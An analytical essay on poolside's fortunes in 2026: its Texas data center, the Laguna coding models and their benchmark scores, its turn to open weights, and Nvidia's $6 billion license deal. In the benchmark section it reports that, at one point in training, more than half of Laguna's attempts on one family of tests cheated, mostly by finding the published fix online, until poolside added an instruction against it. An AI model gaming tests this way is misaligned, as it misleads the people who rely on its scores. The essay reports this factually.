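Work on the site had started by the spring. Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026), which the site labels as AI-assisted, says satellite images from March showed large-scale grading of the land. In June, PIC was still negotiating over tenants and financing. The listing in Global Energy Monitor's *Project Horizon power station*, which Hoodline also treats as a sign of progress, is weak evidence. It has one 250-megawatt gas unit at the pre-construction stage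 and another 1,750 megawatts that are only announced, and its references are poolside's original announcement and a news report on the CoreWeave partnership.

PIC has also had to reassure the neighbors, as several Texas counties have proposed moratoriums on data centers. Warner and Kant's post had promised air cooling to save water. PIC now describes a closed loop that carries liquid to the chips and is filled with groundwater that isn't fit to drink. Its chief executive, Robert Bonar, told Forbes that the toilets would use more water than the cooling. Both descriptions may refer to the same system, in which liquid takes heat from the chips and air then cools the liquid.

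Published figures for the project's size differ. TNW reported in August 2026 that PIC was building a 1.2-gigawatt data center, but Poolside Infrastructure Company (2026), announcing a new chief financial officer on August 17, called Horizon "a 400 MW data center". The company's figure is the better one for what it was developing at the time, and it matches the capacity poolside had discussed with Google. TNW's number might include later phases. At the ratio Kant gave, a 400-megawatt data center would hold about 200,000 GPUs, a fifth of the original plan but five times the cluster that poolside lost.

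The new finance chief, Justin Lagasse, came from the energy company Avangrid. He said the constraint on AI was the ability to supply firm power "at gigawatt scale, on an AI timeline", which is close to what Warner had been saying since 2024. PIC said in its announcement that its data center would help power frontier AI models, but named no tenant that would train or run them.

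## What poolside did without the cluster, and how the forecast has held up

After losing the CoreWeave cluster, poolside kept training models on the older GPUs it still had. Between April and July 2026 it released four models under the name Laguna. They are a fairly direct test of Warner's argument, because poolside trained the best of them on about a tenth as many GPUs as it had wanted.

### The Laguna models

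The first two, Laguna M.1 and Laguna XS.2, came out in late April. *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1* (Kant and Warner, 2026) called M.1 poolside's most capable model, though the company had pre-trained it the year before. XS.2 was newer, much smaller, and the company's first open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. Until then poolside had concentrated on government and public-sector customers, according to The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model* (2026). XS 2.1 followed around the start of July, and Laguna S 2.1, the strongest of the four, on July 21.

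Laguna S 2.1 has 118 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 8 billion of them for each token, or small piece of text. It is a mixture of experts, a network made up of many smaller networks, with a router that picks a few of them for each token. Running it therefore takes about as much computation as running a model with 8 billion parameters, although it can store far more information. At four bits each, the parameters take up 59 gigabytes, which fits on Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer.

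Poolside (2026) said in its press release that the training took less than four weeks on 4,000 H200 GPUs, which is less than 2.7 million GPU-hours (4,000 × 24 × 28). The lost cluster, which had newer chips, could have supplied as many GPU-hours in less than three days.

Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) gives a longer period, saying that pre-training started on 4,096 GPUs 60 days before the release. If all of them had been used for the model throughout, the total would be 5.9 million GPU-hours. The four weeks may cover only the main training run, although the press release says "end to end". Neither figure includes earlier experiments. In Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast interview recorded in July, Kant said the training run was not the expensive part. His researchers were running 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month.

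Poolside published its results beside those of the best closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private. Terminal-Bench gives a model long tasks to carry out by typing commands, and SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE set programming tasks. DeepSWE's tasks are longer and harder to solve in part, so its scores spread out more. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Parameters | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
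|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, closed) | Not public | 88.8 | – | 73.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, open) | 2.8 trillion | 88.3 | – | 69.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed) | Not public | 88.0 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| Laguna S 2.1 (poolside, open) | 118 billion | 70.2 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max (DeepSeek, open) | 1.6 trillion | 64.0 | 55.4 | 9.0 |
| Laguna M.1 (poolside, open) | 225 billion | 44.9 | 49.2 | – |

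Laguna S 2.1 beat a DeepSeek model with more than 13 times as many parameters, and did far better than M.1, which is about twice its size. But it failed nearly three times as many Terminal-Bench tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 33 points lower on DeepSWE. Poolside acknowledged that the model was "not yet at the frontier". The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* (2026) put the Terminal-Bench gap at roughly 10 to 15 points, which is too small. It probably relied on the press release, which included smaller closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic but not their largest.

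Among companies, poolside ranked seventh on both the Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE lists. Warner had promised a fifth model at the level of the top commercial ones.

The scores may slightly overstate Laguna's ability. Poolside tested the model in its own harness, the software through which a model uses tools, while most of the rival DeepSWE scores came from a different one. Poolside admits that Laguna sometimes struggles with other companies' harnesses. At one point in training, more than half of Laguna's attempts on one family of tests showed signs of cheating, mostly because the model had found the published fix online. Poolside added an instruction not to do this, which brought the rate below 2%, and released records of its final test runs so that outsiders can check them.

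### What more GPUs would have changed

Most of the improvement over the XS models came from post-training, the stage in which a model practices tasks after learning from text. Poolside used 409,000 practice environments. The largest group of software tasks reproduced about 38,000 real code changes. Pengming Wang, one of Poolside's heads of applied research, thought the gains came more from the model persisting and checking its own work than from added intelligence.

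The model also uses a lot of computing when it runs. When it reasons before acting, its DeepSWE score rises from 16.5% to 40.4%, and it writes about two and a half times as much text per task. Some of the computing therefore moves from the company that trains the model to whoever runs it. That helps a company with few GPUs, especially if customers run it on their own machines.

Kant told Latent Space that reinforcement learning was his biggest delay and that adding GPUs couldn't shorten it. The limited number of practice tasks restricted how many attempts the model could usefully learn from at once. At that stage poolside was short of tasks as well as chips, and Warner's list of what matters doesn't include tasks.

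Kant said the GPU generation that includes the H200 could train a model of about a trillion parameters, and GB300s one of five or six trillion. He rejected the idea of becoming "king of open source small models" and thought poolside would succeed only if its models grew as large as its competitors'. So losing the cluster probably did limit what poolside could build next, even though Laguna S 2.1 had far fewer than a trillion parameters.

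Poolside's most striking evidence that a small model can catch up is Laguna S 2.1's solution to a mathematics problem that Paul Erdős and three colleagues posed in 1975. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved the problem in January 2026. About six months later, Laguna S 2.1 found a different solution in 68 minutes, for about nine cents. Its training data ended in November 2025, so it can't have copied the earlier answer. However, this is one problem, which poolside chose to publicize, and the DeepSWE results suggest that the model was further behind on long programming jobs.

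### From winning the race to supplying the West

Warner's public message had changed by then. He had done as much as anyone at poolside to center the debate on frontier capability and the capital needed to reach it. In poolside's July announcement, he said, "The West needs open-weight models it can trust, run, and build on," and stressed that companies and governments could run Laguna on their own hardware at a practical cost. The announcement also said that the debate had centered on capability and capital, but that buyers now cared about price, control and whether a supplier's business was sustainable.

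Such a supplier was in demand because most of the leading open models were Chinese. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) describes a dispute that July over a possible American ban on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban and shared an open letter, signed by Meta and Microsoft, on American open-weight models. In August, Latent Space cited figures from AT&T, which already sent 40% of its employees' AI use to open models and wanted to raise that share to 60% to 70%.

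Kant went further than Warner, telling Latent Space that he would rather live in a world with 100 foundation model companies than one with five, "even if I was one of the five". He compared a world in which a handful of companies create all future intelligence to a dystopian novel. In October 2024 Warner had predicted much the same world, with poolside as one of those companies, and had given this as a reason to back it. *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI* (Dotan, 2026) quotes Kant calling the turn to open source "the first and only ideological decision that this company has ever made".

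The timing suggests it was partly a practical decision too. Kant said he and Warner took up the subject again at the beginning of 2026, when poolside lost the cluster. He said he didn't think they could have changed their minds if they had been at the frontier. He also admitted that he didn't fully know how a company could make money from open models.

The number 100 is Kant's hope. He urged researchers to leave their employers and start competitors soon, because catching up may become impossible once AI does much of the work of improving AI. That reasoning is close to Warner's forecast. Kant also called it "very shortsighted" of investors to think there would be only two players. He thinks the field could still stay open, while Warner had described it as largely settled since late 2024.

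### What Nvidia bought

About a month after the Laguna S 2.1 release, poolside stopped trying to compete at the frontier. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to the Model Factory, poolside's internal software for building and training models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 poolside employees and agreed to invest $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, which would give it a thirteenth of the company. All three founders, including Warner and Kant, are staying at poolside.

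The founders told investors that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an "acquihire", a purchase made to get a company's staff. But Kant had said in July that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on the model, so the 109 offers covered nearly all of that group. TNW compares the deal to Nvidia's earlier deals with the chip company Groq and the networking company Enfabrica, in which Nvidia also licensed technology and hired staff without buying either company. Such deals can avoid the regulatory review that a purchase brings.

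Poolside's investors did well, as the $6 billion license fee is nearly ten times the $626 million the company had raised by June 2025. TNW reports that poolside intends to distribute the fee to them by the end of 2027, while Hemmadi (2026) describes a distribution of some of Nvidia's money at $76.20 a share. The $12 billion valuation is the same as in the failed 2025 round, which is odd for a company about to lose most of its technical staff. The valuation may include the license fee, in which case the rest of poolside is worth much less.

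Nvidia paid three times the price of the cluster that poolside couldn't afford. It hasn't explained why, but it makes its own open models, called Nemotron, and TNW says it is working towards one with a trillion parameters. Good open models presumably help Nvidia by giving more people a reason to buy GPUs, while poolside had no second business that would gain in this way.

### What the founders now say about the race

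In their letter to investors, which Latent Space quotes at length, the founders restate the treadmill argument with numbers. They thought 10,000 to 20,000 GB300s could rival the current frontier, but that next year's models would need a "far more than an order of magnitude larger cluster", which means well over 100,000 GPUs. At the lost cluster's price per GPU, the cost would rise from at most $1 billion to well over $5 billion.

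Nobody can check the first estimate, because poolside never had those GPUs. Laguna S 2.1 makes it believable that the team could have built a much better model on them, but 18 or 19 points on Terminal-Bench is a large gap to close.

They added that data center space and contracted compute were also scarce, so money wasn't the only limit. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, says poolside told investors that it couldn't have obtained enough Nvidia hardware on its own to keep competing even in open models. This goes beyond Warner's 2024 claim that few companies could raise the money.

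The founders also predict in the letter that human-level ability will be "fully commoditized by open source models", while superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, probably won't. This is harder to reconcile with Warner's earlier views. He defines AGI as roughly human-level ability and had expected only a handful of companies to reach it, but the founders now expect that everybody will be able to download it.

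Both statements can still be true if a handful of companies train such models and some of them give theirs away. In March 2025, according to EMEA Tribune, Warner likened building models to owning a printing press for cash. But the founders' joint letter says that AI for software, accounting and similar work will become "a low margin commodity", which lowers their estimate of what winning the race is worth.

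The letter also treats data as important again, after Warner had left it off his 2024 list of what would matter. The founders divide valuable problems into those that more intelligence can solve, such as writing software, and those that need real-world experiments, such as curing cancer. They expect most of the profit to come from the experimental problems, where a company can own results that nobody else has.

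Kant was already leaning this way in July, when he told Latent Space that the best size for models doing everyday knowledge work might be one, five or ten trillion parameters, with larger models no longer worth their cost. If so, open models could catch up and stay level for that work. He called the argument self-serving and hopeful. As poolside's own case illustrates, somebody still has to pay for a very large cluster to train a low-margin product. The companies most likely to do so are those that earn their money elsewhere, so models could be cheap and plentiful and still come from only a few producers.

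### The field in late 2026

The top of the field is as small as Warner expected. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google's recovery is good evidence for Warner's forecast. In July its best model on the DeepSWE list, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 37%, slightly below Laguna S 2.1. By the end of October another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index. Google was able to recover within months, whereas poolside got no second chance after missing one payment.

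The Chinese company Moonshot is a more direct test of whether compute determines how fast AI companies progress. A new American rule restricts the use of advanced chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. This is only an expectation, and Moonshot would still be in the race if it released models half as often.

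Moonshot also came close to the leading three companies. Its Kimi K3 was half a point behind the best model on Terminal-Bench in July and four points behind on DeepSWE. The best Chinese models were some months behind the American leaders in late 2026, which is a short lag if Warner is asking who will reach a fixed level of ability.

Other companies behind the leaders have kept releasing models. In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon, like Meta, still trails despite its enormous amounts of compute.

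Reflection AI, an American startup that makes open models, has signed a large contract to rent compute, so new companies can still try to enter the race. The contract is weaker evidence than a finished model would be, since poolside also had a contract, for 40,000 GPUs, in October 2025.

The number of frontier companies depends mostly on where one draws the line. The July figures below come from the lists that Poolside compiled, largely from other organizations' scores. The last row is a guess by a Latent Space host, who was answering Kant's remark about 100 companies:

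| What is counted | Companies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the best DeepSWE score | 3 |
| Within 10 points of the best Terminal-Bench score | 4 |
| Within 20 points of the best DeepSWE score | 5 |
| On either list at all | 15 |
| Model companies there may be room for | About 20 |

The 15 companies are close in number to the roughly 16 that Warner thought in June 2025 had a shot at AGI, though he may have had different ones in mind. The first three rows fit his "handful". A few companies lead, as he said, but many more survive, and several of them give their models away. His forecast that only a handful will reach AGI can't be judged yet, since he thought in May 2025 that AGI could take until 2028.

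Separately, Warner's bet on poolside has gone badly. In June 2025, Konrad reported that Warner and Kant still thought they could win the race. Fourteen months later, they told investors why they couldn't, and said they were "not ready to share the updated vision" for the company. Nvidia's $1 billion investment would pay for the 20,000 GB300s that the founders thought could train a model to rival the current frontier. But nearly all the people who would train that model now have job offers from Nvidia, and the founders estimated that the cluster would be far too small for next year's frontier.
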